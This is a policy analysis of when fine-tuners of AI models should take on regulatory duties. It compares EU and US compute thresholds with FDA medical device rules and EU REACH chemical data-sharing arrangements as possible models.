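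The one-third threshold is also only an indication. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's systemic risk, and a fine-tuner could do that with almost no compute by removing a very capable model's refusals. The Commission could therefore try to treat that fine-tuner as the provider. But it has told fine-tuners to expect duties only above one-third, and a company that relied on this would have reason to complain.

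### Fixed and cumulative counts in American law

SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, set a fixed threshold for when a fine-tuned model became a new covered model. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, quotes the final wording, which required that the base model already be covered, that the fine-tuning use at least 3 × 10^25 operations, and that the computing cost more than $10 million. Below that threshold, the result would have remained a derivative of the original model (Foley & Lardner, 2024). The bill would have restricted the release of dangerous derivatives as well as dangerous originals, so the original developer would have had to consider what others might do with its model.

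The $10 million condition would have made no difference at first, because 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million at the prices assumed here. It would have started to exempt fine-tuners once computing prices fell to about a quarter of that level.

For a base model trained with 10^26 operations, the Californian threshold was 30% of the original compute, almost the same as the EU's. For one trained with 10^27, it was only 3%. A fixed threshold thus becomes stricter as base models grow. This makes some sense if larger models are more dangerous to modify, but the threshold was still far too high to cover anyone who only removed a model's refusals.

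SB 53, the law California did adopt, adds together the compute used in original and later training, with no separate threshold for fine-tuning. Whether this makes a light fine-tuner a frontier developer depends on two definitions in the statute, which CounselStack reproduces.

The 10^26 operations that define a frontier model include both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, such a model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Suppose a university group spends 2 × 10^19 operations fine-tuning an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 to train. The modified model is a frontier model, but on a plain reading the group is not a frontier developer, because it has used only a five-millionth of the threshold.

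One can also argue for the opposite reading, because the definition of a developer refers back to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the original training run. If the same counting method applies to the developer, the group must count the compute that someone else paid for.

Lawyers and commentators have come down on both sides:

| Source | Does SB 53 cover someone who fine-tunes another developer's frontier model? |
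|---|---|
| Curl | Seemingly yes, because the law counts compute across all stages |
| Out of Control | No, because the developer must have used the compute itself |
| Glassman | Yes, if the company has more than $500 million in revenue |
| JD Supra | No direct answer, but firms should add up the compute behind every model they modify |

Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, worries that if officials count the base model's compute, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a Qwen model for customer service. If they don't, companies that build advanced products on open-weight models might escape the law. *More on SB 53*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control from before the bill passed, argues that a large company can avoid the heavier duties by customising someone else's model. A reader objected in the comments by quoting the rule on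 cumulative compute.

Glassman, in *California's SB 53*, gives the broadest description of the law, saying it covers large companies that train, fine-tune or deploy a frontier model. This is too broad, because the definition of a developer doesn't mention deployment. The advice in JD Supra's *California SB 53* is sensible for a cautious company, but it doesn't settle whom the law covers.

The narrower reading is better. If training a frontier model in the cumulative sense were enough, the words about what the person "has used" would add nothing. The law's instructions for updating its definitions also support the narrower reading. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the term should apply to developers "who are themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". That description does not fit a university group making a small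 change to a downloaded model.

Even the broader reading would probably not cover Composer 2. Its total would exceed 10^26 operations only if Moonshot had trained Kimi K2.5 on about 130 trillion tokens. The cumulative count could therefore cover a developer who makes a trivial change to a very large model but not a company that did three-quarters of the training itself.

Curl proposes counting all the compute but limiting the law to companies with a substantial business in developing AI. This would exempt Airbnb, and probably the university group, but a regulator would still need to know the base model's compute. Alibaba has not disclosed it for Qwen, and SB 53 has no fallback figure like the EU's. Adding one would be an easy improvement and would help developers tell whether the law covers them, a factor that the state's yearly review must consider, according to Goodwin's *California Moves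 to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

The federal FRONTIER Act would make the problem worse. The House text again includes the original training run in the compute count, but omits California's wording about the computing power the person has used. It defines a frontier developer as any entity that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model with enough computing power. A company that lightly fine-tunes a model above 10^26 operations could argue that it modified the model and did not train it, but this argument is weak because the bill counts fine-tuning towards training compute. Adding one sentence to the bill could exempt such companies.

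The bill also uses the term "substantial modification", but mainly to decide when a frontier developer must publish a new transparency report. The term means a significant change in how the developer deploys a model, such as releasing its parameters or adding a feature, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Releasing the parameters is a useful example because the developer can't reverse it. The examples don't include retraining. Officials would have 180 days after the bill becomes law to write the criteria, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan, so a company can't yet tell which changes would require a report.

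The table applies the four measures to some invented fine-tuners and to Cursor. It shows whether each would become responsible as the developer or provider of the modified model.

| Modification | EU guidelines | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens on a base of 3 × 10^24 operations | No | No | No | No |
| Composer 2 | Probably | No | No | No |
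| 2 × 10^19 operations on a base of 2 × 10^26 | No | No | Probably not | Possibly |
| 4 × 10^25 operations on a base of 2 × 10^26 | No | Yes | Probably not | Possibly |

### Compute, behaviour or purpose

Compute is a predictable trigger. A fine-tuner can calculate it before starting, at no cost, and a regulator can check it against records of chip use. The paper from the Institute for Law & AI lists these advantages but notes that compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. The connection between compute and risk is even weaker for fine-tuning, because training on a hundred examples can be enough to make a model stop refusing harmful requests.

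The Commission considered measuring the change in the model directly. In a study for its research centre, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) suggest comparing the original and modified models' scores across a range of abilities or their answers to the same questions. They also describe indirect measures, such as the compute and data used in the modification. The study was one of several that informed the Commission's guidelines, which take the indirect approach.

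A direct measure of how a model's behavior changed would catch changes that a compute rule misses. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives the example of a model that recommended urgent medical care in 29.0% of cases before fine-tuning and 10.8% after. That drop is relevant to patients' safety, however little compute caused it. But the Act's rules on modified high-risk systems set no numerical threshold for the size of a change, and the paper leaves the question to lawyers.

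Setting that number would be difficult. Fine-tuning is supposed to change a model's answers, so a regulator would have to separate harmful changes from intended ones. Results also vary by chance. Fraser and colleagues found gaps of up to nine percentage points between training runs that differed only in the random seed. With a limit of five percentage points, two companies that had done the same thing could fall on opposite sides of it.

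A behavioural trigger also requires every fine-tuner to run the test to find out whether the law applies. Testing refusals costs a few thousand euros per model, mostly in staff time. If all fine-tuners have to pay for the test anyway, it would be simpler for the law to require the test directly and require further action only when the result is bad.

Purpose is easier to determine and more closely tied to harm. The EU already uses it for AI systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone who adapts an ordinary system for a high-risk area such as recruitment can take on new duties, however small the technical change. A company usually knows what it is selling its product for, but CERRE adds that the intended purpose of general-purpose models and agents can be hard to identify. Someone who uploads an uncensored model need not state a purpose.

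Lawmakers could also decide who must test based on the base model's capability. Williams and colleagues see a stronger case for regulating modifications of highly capable models. They also point out that a fine-tuner who holds the parameters may be better placed to find and reduce new risks than one who works through an upstream developer's servers. A law could therefore require a short refusal test from anyone who publishes a modified version of an officially listed model. Fine-tuners would know in advance whether the duty applied, without estimating compute or measuring the change. The rule would also cover many harmless modifications, so it is reasonable only if the test stays cheap.

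The one-third rule is better suited to documentation and copyright obligations, because a fine-tuner who exceeds the threshold has usually added a lot of new data that the upstream developer's records don't cover.

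## Medical devices: risk classes, reduced fees and rules for changed products

When somebody alters a medical device, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mainly considers whether it now performs differently or less safely. American law has dealt with modified devices for decades without anything like a compute threshold.

### Three classes of risk

The FDA assigns each type of medical device to one of three risk classes. Makers in every class must normally register with the FDA, run a quality system, label their products properly and report deaths and serious injuries. The classes differ mainly in what a maker must do before selling a device.

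| Class | Example | Usual step before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I, lowest risk | Elastic bandage | None |
| II | Powered wheelchair | Show that the device is equivalent to one already on the market |
| III, highest risk | Pacemaker | Provide scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective |

A two-person company that makes pacemakers thus needs the same kind of evidence as a multinational.

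The class II procedure is called a 510(k), after a section of the statute. The maker picks a "predicate", a similar device that is already legally on sale, and shows that its own device has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker also needs data showing that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk has no predicate, so its maker uses a longer procedure called De Novo. Later devices can use the new device as their predicate. Class III devices need full premarket approval.

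Nearly all AI-enabled medical devices authorised in the US reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally marketed. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, of which 1,553 were 510(k) clearances, 40 were De Novo grants and 21 were full approvals. Twenty-two of the De Novo grants created categories that other devices then used, leading to 181 further clearances.

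Risk classes work for medical devices because each device has a stated purpose. Software that looks for strokes on brain scans does one job, so reviewers can estimate what happens when it fails. The EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems also classify by purpose, which suits a tool that sorts CVs. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so a regulator would have to classify it by what it can do, such as help with a pathogen.

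The FDA has the same difficulty with devices built on such models. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI with 26 questions for the public, some about reviewing a device's "competency" before sale (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The discussion paper has no legal force. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### Fees and discounts

The FDA charges makers for reviewing their applications, and small firms pay less. FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* gives these rates for October 2026 to September 2027:

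| Fee | Standard | Small business |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| De Novo | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| Premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 |
| Annual registration | $13,785 | $13,785 |

According to FDA's *Reduced or Waived Medical Device User Fees*, a business qualifies for the reduced rates if it and its affiliates had no more than $100 million in sales in the latest tax year. A business with sales of $30 million or less pays nothing for its first premarket approval application. Firms with sales of up to $1 million can ask the FDA to waive the registration fee, but they must have paid it in an earlier year and must prove financial hardship. The agency currently accepts only active bankruptcy as proof.

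The registration fee therefore takes the largest share of sales from the smallest firms. A start-up with $1 million in sales that files one 510(k) pays $20,948 in fees that year, or 2.1% of its sales, and two-thirds of that is the registration fee. A company with $500 million in sales pays $42,438 for registration and the same filing, or less than 0.01% of its sales. The registration fee also rose 21% from the previous year, compared with 10% for the 510(k) fee.

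An inexperienced firm can also lose the discount through a procedural mistake. It has to apply for small-business status again every year, and a decision can take 60 days. If it files its device application before the decision arrives, it pays the full fee and gets no refund.

A fee discount appeals to safety regulators mainly because it keeps the evidence requirements the same. But it doesn't reduce the cost of testing, so most fine-tuners would gain more from a free standard test.

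Newcomers have entered medical AI even though small firms get no exemption. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 67.8% of 740 manufacturers have only one authorised device. Some of those are large companies with a single AI product, and the data exclude start-ups that gave up before filing.

### Pioneers and followers

Small firms seem to suffer more from uncertainty about what the regulator wants. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern found that approval took 34% (7.2 months) longer for the first high-risk device of a new type than for later devices of the same type. She estimated that this delay costs more than 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market. Small firms were less likely to be first with a new type of device, which fits the idea that they find the delay harder to finance.

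Technological novelty explained little of the difference. Approval times fell after the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device, which suggests that much of the delay for pioneers comes from working out with the agency what evidence is sufficient.

More recent AI devices show a similar gap. In 2024 the median review took 151 days for a 510(k) and 372 days for a De Novo request, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025). This comparison is harder to interpret than Stern's because a De Novo review covers more and only nine devices took that route. But both results suggest that an AI regulator could help small developers considerably by publishing a test and a passing score before the duty takes effect.

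Showing equivalence to an earlier device, called the predicate, is cheaper for later manufacturers, but it can pass faults from one product to the next. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) examined 510(k) devices that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I recalls are the most serious kind, for faults that could cause grave injury or death. Among the recalled devices with identifiable predicates, 44% had relied on a predicate that had itself had a Class I recall. In a comparison with matched devices, relying on such a predicate was associated with 6.4 times the risk of a Class I recall.

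Some of that difference may reflect the type of product. Infusion pumps, for instance, are dangerous when they fail, so both old and new models will appear often in recall records. Matching reduces this problem but does not remove it. The result is still a strong reason to check whether an earlier product turned out to be faulty before accepting it as evidence for a new one.

Another weakness is that AI devices may be compared with quite different products. Almarie and colleagues found that 35% of the predicates behind the 2024 clearances did not use machine learning. Only 29% of the public summaries reported both how often the device caught the condition and how often it correctly ruled it out. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) examined 903 AI devices and found that recalls were more likely when information on the supporting clinical studies was missing. Missing information may be a sign of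 weak testing or of a careless company.

An AI law could use the same shortcut by letting a fine-tuner rely on the upstream developer's tests for everything the fine-tune left unchanged, which would save small teams a great deal of work. But fine-tuners often start from another fine-tune, so a fault or missing test in an early model could carry over to many later ones. A fine-tuner should at least have to stop relying on a base model's tests once that model's developer has withdrawn them or reported a serious fault.

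### When a maker changes its own device

A maker of a 510(k) device must file again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it greatly alters the intended use. The maker decides whether a change meets this test and records its reasons, which inspectors can read later. For class III devices, the fee depends on the type of change. A notice about a manufacturing change costs $10,188, a typical application to change the design costs $95,510, and a major change that needs substantial new clinical data costs $509,386. Small firms pay half the fee for a manufacturing notice and a quarter of the other two fees.

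This arrangement works badly for software that its maker retrains every few months. A start-up that needed a new 510(k) for each of four updates would pay $28,652 at the reduced rate. At the 2024 median of 151 days for AI devices, four consecutive reviews would take about 20 months. Some changes to a maker's own device qualify for a faster version of the 510(k), but each still requires an application.

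Congress addressed the problem in 2022 by authorising the predetermined change control plan, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* recounts. The maker submits the plan with its original application. If the FDA accepts it, the maker can later make the changes it describes without filing again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts:

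- a description of the planned changes
- the method for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their likely effects

The plan does not allow a maker to add a new intended use, let the device learn without supervision, or substitute any model it chooses, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. Changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rules.

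For example, the FDA authorised a plan for Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a form of lung scarring, together with the original device. When the developers retrained the model, the update had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the first version, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. They kept each patient's data in a single dataset, so the model could not do well by recognising patients from its training. They also had to show that the new version did no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients.

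A careful fine-tuner would do something similar. The farm-software company could commit, in a single plan, to retraining the same base model each quarter on new customer questions, running the same safety test, and publishing only if the results were no worse. Such a plan would help little under current AI laws, because they rarely require approval before release. It would be more useful under a rule like the FRONTIER Act's, which requires a new transparency report after a substantial modification. With a plan, one report could cover a year of similar updates.

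Few device makers have used the plans so far, though researchers disagree on how few:

| Source | AI devices counted | Devices with a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Almarie and colleagues | 168 authorised in 2024 | 28 (16.7%) |
| Innolitics | 295 cleared in 2025 | 30 (10%) |
| Dabek and colleagues | 794 authorised in 2023–2025 | 43 (5.4%) |

The middle row is a count by the consultancy Innolitics, from its *2025 Year in Review*, and the last row comes from *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026). The first two rows already add up to 58, so the figures can't all be right under one definition. Inconsistent FDA records may be part of the cause. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found that the agency's database and its summaries of individual devices disagreed for 9 of 34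 radiology devices with plans.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a missed opportunity and conclude that some barriers remain unidentified. They found that makers with differing levels of experience had obtained plans, so inexperience doesn't seem to be the main obstacle (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Some makers probably don't intend to retrain their models. Others may find it hard to specify future changes precisely enough, which would be a bigger problem for fine-tuners, whose base models improve every few months. Replacing the base model is an open-ended change that would be hard to cover in a plan.

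Outsiders can also learn little about how well the plans work. Dabek's team checked the plans' public summaries for four elements, including how users would hear of an update, and found all four for only 72% of the plans. The review of radiology devices found no public mention of continuous monitoring or of results that would trigger retraining.

The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems. A major change normally requires a new conformity assessment, unless the provider described the change in advance during the first one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. Small providers would benefit from an official example, because without one they may learn that their description was too vague only after releasing the update.

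### A petition to exempt experienced makers

Harrison.ai, which makes AI for radiology, asked the FDA to go further than pre-approved changes and exempt certain image-reading software from 510(k) review if the maker already had a clearance for a related product. In return, the maker would follow a plan to monitor the software after sale, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*.

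The FDA refused the exemption in April 2026. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes the agency's view that an earlier clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in developing even that device. The FDA had evidence for this view. In one category of image-reading software, it had put every application over several years on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those applicants already had a clearance.

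The agency also rejected the argument that radiologists would notice a faulty update. In breast screening, a doctor often can't tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy. Users of a fine-tuned chatbot are usually less able to spot errors than a radiologist, since they may have asked because they don't know the answer.

An exemption based on past clearances would also have favoured established companies, because a start-up would have needed a full review for its first product while older competitors released new ones without review. An AI law that gave trusted developers lighter duties would have the same drawback. The FDA's experience also suggests that trust based on an earlier product is often misplaced.

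### When somebody else changes the device

Hospitals and independent workshops repair many devices they did not make. The FDA distinguishes servicing, which returns a device to its maker's specifications, from remanufacturing, which significantly changes the device's performance, safety or intended use. A remanufacturer takes on the duties of a manufacturer. It must register, run a quality system, report injuries and obtain any clearance or approval the altered device needs.

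The distinction grew more important after complaints about bad repairs. In 2018 the FDA reviewed the complaints and accident reports that blamed poor servicing for injuries and deaths, and concluded that most of them actually involved remanufacturing. FDA's *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* (2024) explains where the line falls, with examples such as these:

| Work done | Remanufacturing? | Reason |
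|---|---|---|
| Replacing a cracked endoscope lens with one of the same material and optical properties | No | Tests show the same performance |
| Fitting a better lens from another of the maker's endoscopes | Yes | The image no longer matches the specification |
| Fitting a wheelchair motor with a different power and top speed | Yes | The chair can go faster than intended |
| Installing a software patch that the maker authorised | No | The patch maintains the original specification |
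| Making software written for Windows run on Linux | Yes | The redesign brings new risks |

The guidance is not binding, but the definition comes from a regulation that is. The second example shows that improvements count. A workshop must check whether its work changed the device significantly, even if it didn't intend that. It must also consider the combined effect of several small changes, always comparing the result with the device the original maker put on the market. The EU's guidance on AI models leaves that point open.

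The FDA treats software changes more strictly than hardware changes. For a replacement part, a workshop can follow a flowchart and estimate the risks. The FDA considers such estimates unsuitable for software because traditional statistical methods can't be used to calculate the probability of a software failure. It therefore lists 13 activities that are probably not remanufacturing, including backing up data, restoring an earlier version and installing updates from the maker. Other software changes are likely to be remanufacturing unless the workshop can document why they are not.

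This test would give very different results from the EU's one-third rule if it were applied to AI models. The guidance treats removing or bypassing a safety feature, such as an alarm, as a likely sign of remanufacturing. Stripping out a model's refusals is similar, and the small amount of compute it takes would not matter. The clinical assistant that became less safe by accident would also count as remanufactured, so its developers would be responsible for it as a new product.

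The test would also cover most harmless fine-tunes, since people fine-tune models to change how they perform. Such a broad definition works in device law because the duties depend on the risk class, and someone who remanufactures a simple class I product usually needs no clearance. An AI law that copied the definition but gave every fine-tuner the full duties of a model provider would be far harsher. The farm-software company should become responsible for its own version, but at its level of risk that might mean a short test and a record of the changes.

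A workshop also has a specification to compare its result with, such as a pump's stated flow rate. A fine-tuner often has none, because few upstream developers publish how often their model should refuse dangerous requests, or on which test. Without such a figure, a fine-tuner can only measure the base model and treat the result as the specification. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering something similar for generative devices, in a discussion paper that suggests running modified devices through a benchmark again.

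The same paper proposes letting developers of base models voluntarily file confidential information about them with the FDA, which would consult it when reviewing devices built on those models. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a maker of gel capsules that gives the regulator its recipe without sharing it with the drug companies that buy the capsules. The device maker would get a better-informed review but would not learn anything about the base model, so it could still miss a danger while building the product.

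The FDA's list of safe activities includes updates that the original maker has authorised. An open-weight licence authorises almost any modification, so if an AI rule copied this exception unchanged, every fine-tuner could claim the upstream developer's permission and avoid responsibility. The AI rule would have to limit the exception to specific changes that the upstream developer has tested.

Enforcement is the part of device regulation that transfers least well to AI. The FDA can inspect a registered workshop, and hospitals have good reason to choose suppliers that follow the rules. Even so, Morgan Lewis' *FDA Clarifies Distinction Between Device Remanufacturing and Servicing in Final Guidance* (2024) notes that the agency generally does not require independent firms that only service devices to comply with its device rules. It concentrates on firms that alter devices. An AI regulator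 could set the same priority, but many of the people who remove refusals from models publish under an account name and have no premises or customers.

### Europe's certification queue

The EU's Medical Device Regulation shows the risk of introducing strict duties before anyone has the capacity to check compliance. It has applied since May 2021, a year later than planned, and requires more clinical evidence than the old rules did. It also moved much medical software into higher risk classes, where the maker needs a certificate from a notified body. Devices already on sale needed new certificates too, even if they had not changed.

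The notified bodies could not keep up with applications. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 under the new rules and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission. Certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024 at the latest. In March 2023 legislators extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. To get the extra time, a maker had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign an agreement with one by that September, so a small firm that no notified body would accept could not benefit.

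In a 2022 survey of manufacturers by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, certification typically took 13 to 18 months, and about half of the respondents said they were giving the EU lower priority for launching new devices or expected to. The association was lobbying for changes, and stated plans to launch elsewhere are weaker evidence than actual withdrawals. But the Commission's own figures also show a certification backlog, and companies with only one product are least able to wait 18 months to sell it.

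The regulation contained little relief for small firms. Every maker needs a qualified person responsible for compliance. Micro and small enterprises may use an outside expert instead of an employee, which saves a salary but does not shorten the wait for certification.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broader reform that would end the five-year limit on certificates and reduce certification fees for the smallest companies. Makers of unchanged devices would no longer have to renew their certificates on a set schedule. Like the AI Omnibus, the proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to take effect.

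The AI Act has started to follow the same course, with late standards, postponed deadlines and doubts about whether there will be enough certification bodies. Delays helped device makers that had put off the work, but those that had paid for early certificates got nothing back. Small AI developers don't have to wait for a certification body if they can run the test themselves, so legislators have good reason to require outside certification only for the products where a mistake would do the most harm.

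## Chemicals: duties by tonnage and shared test data

Under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, companies that make or import the same substance share safety evidence, whereas most makers of medical devices pay for their own. This makes REACH a useful model for fine-tuners who want to reuse an upstream developer's tests. Its tonnage thresholds also resemble the compute thresholds in current AI laws.

### What each tonnage band requires

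A company must register any substance that it makes in the EU, or imports, in quantities of at least one tonne a year. To register, it sends the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) a dossier on the substance's properties, uses and hazards. The law counts tonnage per company, so two companies that each make six tonnes of the same substance both stay in the lowest band, although twelve tonnes reach the market.

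A table from the French research organisation CNRS shows that the required data increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. ECHA's one-off fee also rises. The fees below are for companies that register jointly with others, and come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2067* (2025).

| Tonnes a year | Main data added | Fee, large company | Fee, micro-enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
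| 1–10 | Physical and chemical properties, and sometimes basic toxicity tests | €1,558 | €65 |
| 10–100 | More short-term toxicity tests and a chemical safety report | €4,190 | €175 |
| 100–1,000 | Longer animal studies, including effects on unborn offspring | €11,204 | €469 |
| Over 1,000 | The most demanding long-term studies, for instance on fertility | €30,202 | €1,264 |

Tonnage is a sensible starting point for setting duties because a larger quantity usually means more exposure and brings in more money to pay for tests. If a company recovers the cost of a €100,000 study from one year's sales, the study adds about €111 to the price of each tonne when the company sells 900 tonnes, and over €11,000 when it sells nine.

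### Where hazard overrides tonnage

In the lowest band, companies can often skip the toxicity tests for substances that were on the market before REACH. They submit the physical and chemical data, plus whatever they already know about toxicity. Under the *Criteria for substances registered in quantities between 1 and 10 tonnes* (2020), a company loses this relief in either of two cases:

- Tests or computer predictions suggest that the substance causes cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm, or that it persists in the environment and builds up in living things.
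- The substance probably belongs in some other hazard class, and its uses are widely dispersed, as in consumer products.

A severe hazard thus triggers the full set of basic tests wherever people use the substance, while a milder one does so only if exposure is hard to control. In ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017), a hobby glue ingredient with no signs of danger qualifies for the reduced data requirements, but a substance that may need a hazard label requires the full set if it is in a consumer article.

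To help companies decide, ECHA published an inventory of 64,899 entries that probably meet the criteria, according to *ECHA Publishes Annex III Inventory* (2016). A company can rebut a listing and still use the reduced set, for example if it has data showing that a suspected carcinogen is harmless, but it must keep its reasoning for inspectors.

Registration deadlines also depended on hazard. The first, in November 2010, was mainly for substances above 1,000 tonnes, but it also covered known carcinogens and similar substances from one tonne, according to the Cyprus Ministry of Labour's *What applies after 31.5.2018*. Makers of other low-volume substances had until May 2018.

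The override applies only if someone has noticed a warning sign. A company must search databases and check predictions, but if it finds nothing, it need not run toxicity tests. A hazard that nobody has studied and no software predicts can go unnoticed. Even when the override applies, the company need not write a chemical safety report, which describes how to control exposure. REACH requires that report only from 10 tonnes, even for carcinogens, although a European Commission staff paper set out the case for requiring it for carcinogens below that threshold.

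### One small producer's registration

Suppose a company with eight employees starts making six tonnes a year of a solid organic chemical. It first sends an inquiry to ECHA, which receives about 5,000 a year and puts the company in touch with those that have already registered the substance. One of them, the lead registrant, has filed a joint dossier containing the main safety data.

The newcomer then compares the data it holds with the legal list. ECHA's guide works through a similar case. The producer has no boiling point for its substance, but the substance melts at 350°C, and the rules require neither a boiling point nor a vapour pressure for solids that melt above 300°C. The producer finds the substance's solubility in water in handbooks, and ECHA accepts the figure if several independent sources support it. The one remaining physical test measures how the substance divides between water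 and an oily solvent, which indicates whether it might build up in the body. The producer orders this test from a laboratory.

If the company also needs toxicity data, it can again skip some tests. The substance in ECHA's example burns skin, so nobody has to test whether it irritates eyes, causes skin allergies or is poisonous when swallowed. The company still needs data on the substance's effects on small water animals and algae, and on whether it causes mutations in bacteria. It asks the other registrants for those studies before ordering new ones.

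If the studies exist, the company buys a letter of access, which lets it rely on them in its own registration whether or not it receives the full reports. It then files a short dossier that refers to the joint one and pays ECHA €65. Most companies take this route. At the 2013 deadline, 8,317 of 9,030 registrations belonged to joint submissions, which averaged just under four companies each, according to ECHA.

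### Who pays for shared tests

For studies on vertebrate animals, sharing is compulsory. The article on *Sharing of data involving tests* (2019) says that a company must ask for an existing study instead of repeating it, and that the owner must prove the study's cost within a month. For other studies, asking is optional. In both cases the parties must try to agree on a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory price.

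These principles proved too vague for small companies. After the first two deadlines, the Commission concluded that data sharing had fallen short of expectations and that this had been "especially prejudicial to small and medium size enterprises". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) therefore added more precise rules:

- The agreement must list the cost of each study and the legal requirement it meets.
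- It must list and justify administrative costs separately.
- A company pays only for data that it must itself submit.
- Earlier members get part of their money back when another company joins.
- If the members can't agree on a formula, they pay equal shares.
- They must keep yearly records for at least 12 years and show them to any member free of charge.

Under the equal-shares rule, if studies cost C and n companies need them, each pays C/n. When another company joins, it pays C/(n + 1), and each earlier member gets back:

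C/n − C/(n + 1) = C/(n(n + 1))

If four members share studies worth €60,000, each pays €15,000. When a fifth company joins, it pays €12,000, and each of the first four gets a €3,000 refund. The parties can skip refunds that would cost more to process than they are worth.

The rule that companies pay only for the data they need probably matters most to small producers. Suppose five companies share a dossier containing €1 million of studies, and the lead registrant makes over 1,000 tonnes. The six-tonne producer is in the lowest band, which requires only €60,000 of those studies. Splitting the full amount equally would cost it €200,000, but under the 2016 rule it owes a fifth of the €60,000, or €12,000.

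A micro-enterprise in the lowest tonnage band pays ECHA €1,493 less in fees than a large company. If its share of the data costs €12,000, the discount lowers its total bill by 11%. Equal shares are also not adjusted for revenue, so the group member with the lowest revenue pays the largest percentage of its sales.

### Disputes over price

The owner of a study has a reason to overcharge, since the buyer is usually a competitor who can't sell the substance without registering it. REACH limits the owner's power to do so. The parties can go to arbitration, under the chapter on *Objectives and general rules* (2015). If talks fail, the buyer can bring the dispute to ECHA, which considers whether each side followed the rules on itemising costs, sharing them and giving refunds.

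ECHA doesn't set a price, but it can let the newcomer use the data, generally once the newcomer has paid a share of the cost. The owner can then claim whatever is still due in a national court, but can't keep a competitor out just by refusing to agree. ECHA handled every such dispute in 2025 within the legal deadline, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). But small companies still need the time and skill to negotiate in good faith and document it, and some probably overpay to avoid the trouble.

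The owner's right to payment also expires twelve years after a company submits a study summary, and others can then use the summary to register for free. Data filed for the 2010 deadline became free in 2022, so late entrants to old markets now pay less than the first registrants did.

### Large companies in the small bands

Sharing test data saves the most when many companies need the same data. *Data Analysis of REACH Registration from 2010-2018*, by the chemicals consultancy CIRS Group, gives totals for each tonnage band shortly after the last registration deadline. We can use these totals to calculate the average number of registrations per substance.

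| Tonnes a year | Completed registrations | Substances | Registrations per substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 14,685 | 5,908 | 2.5 |
| 10–100 | 11,080 | 3,957 | 2.8 |
| 100–1,000 | 12,489 | 3,517 | 3.6 |
| Over 1,000 | 20,113 | 2,278 | 8.8 |

Companies in the lowest tonnage band therefore have the fewest partners in that band to share costs with. Some can share with larger producers of the same substance, but a company that is the only producer of a speciality chemical pays for everything itself.

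The 2018 deadline covered substances between 1 and 100 tonnes. ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018) counted 32,515 completed registrations, of which SMEs had submitted only 16%, although small companies might be expected to dominate at these tonnages. Their share had been 19% at the 2013 deadline, which covered substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes. SMEs, only 296 of them micro-enterprises, made up a quarter of the companies that registered in 2018 but averaged four registrations each, compared with seven for large companies.

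Large companies make many substances in small quantities, so lighter duties for small tonnages mostly helped large companies. A compute threshold meant to help start-ups has the same weakness, because a company such as Google can train any number of models below it.

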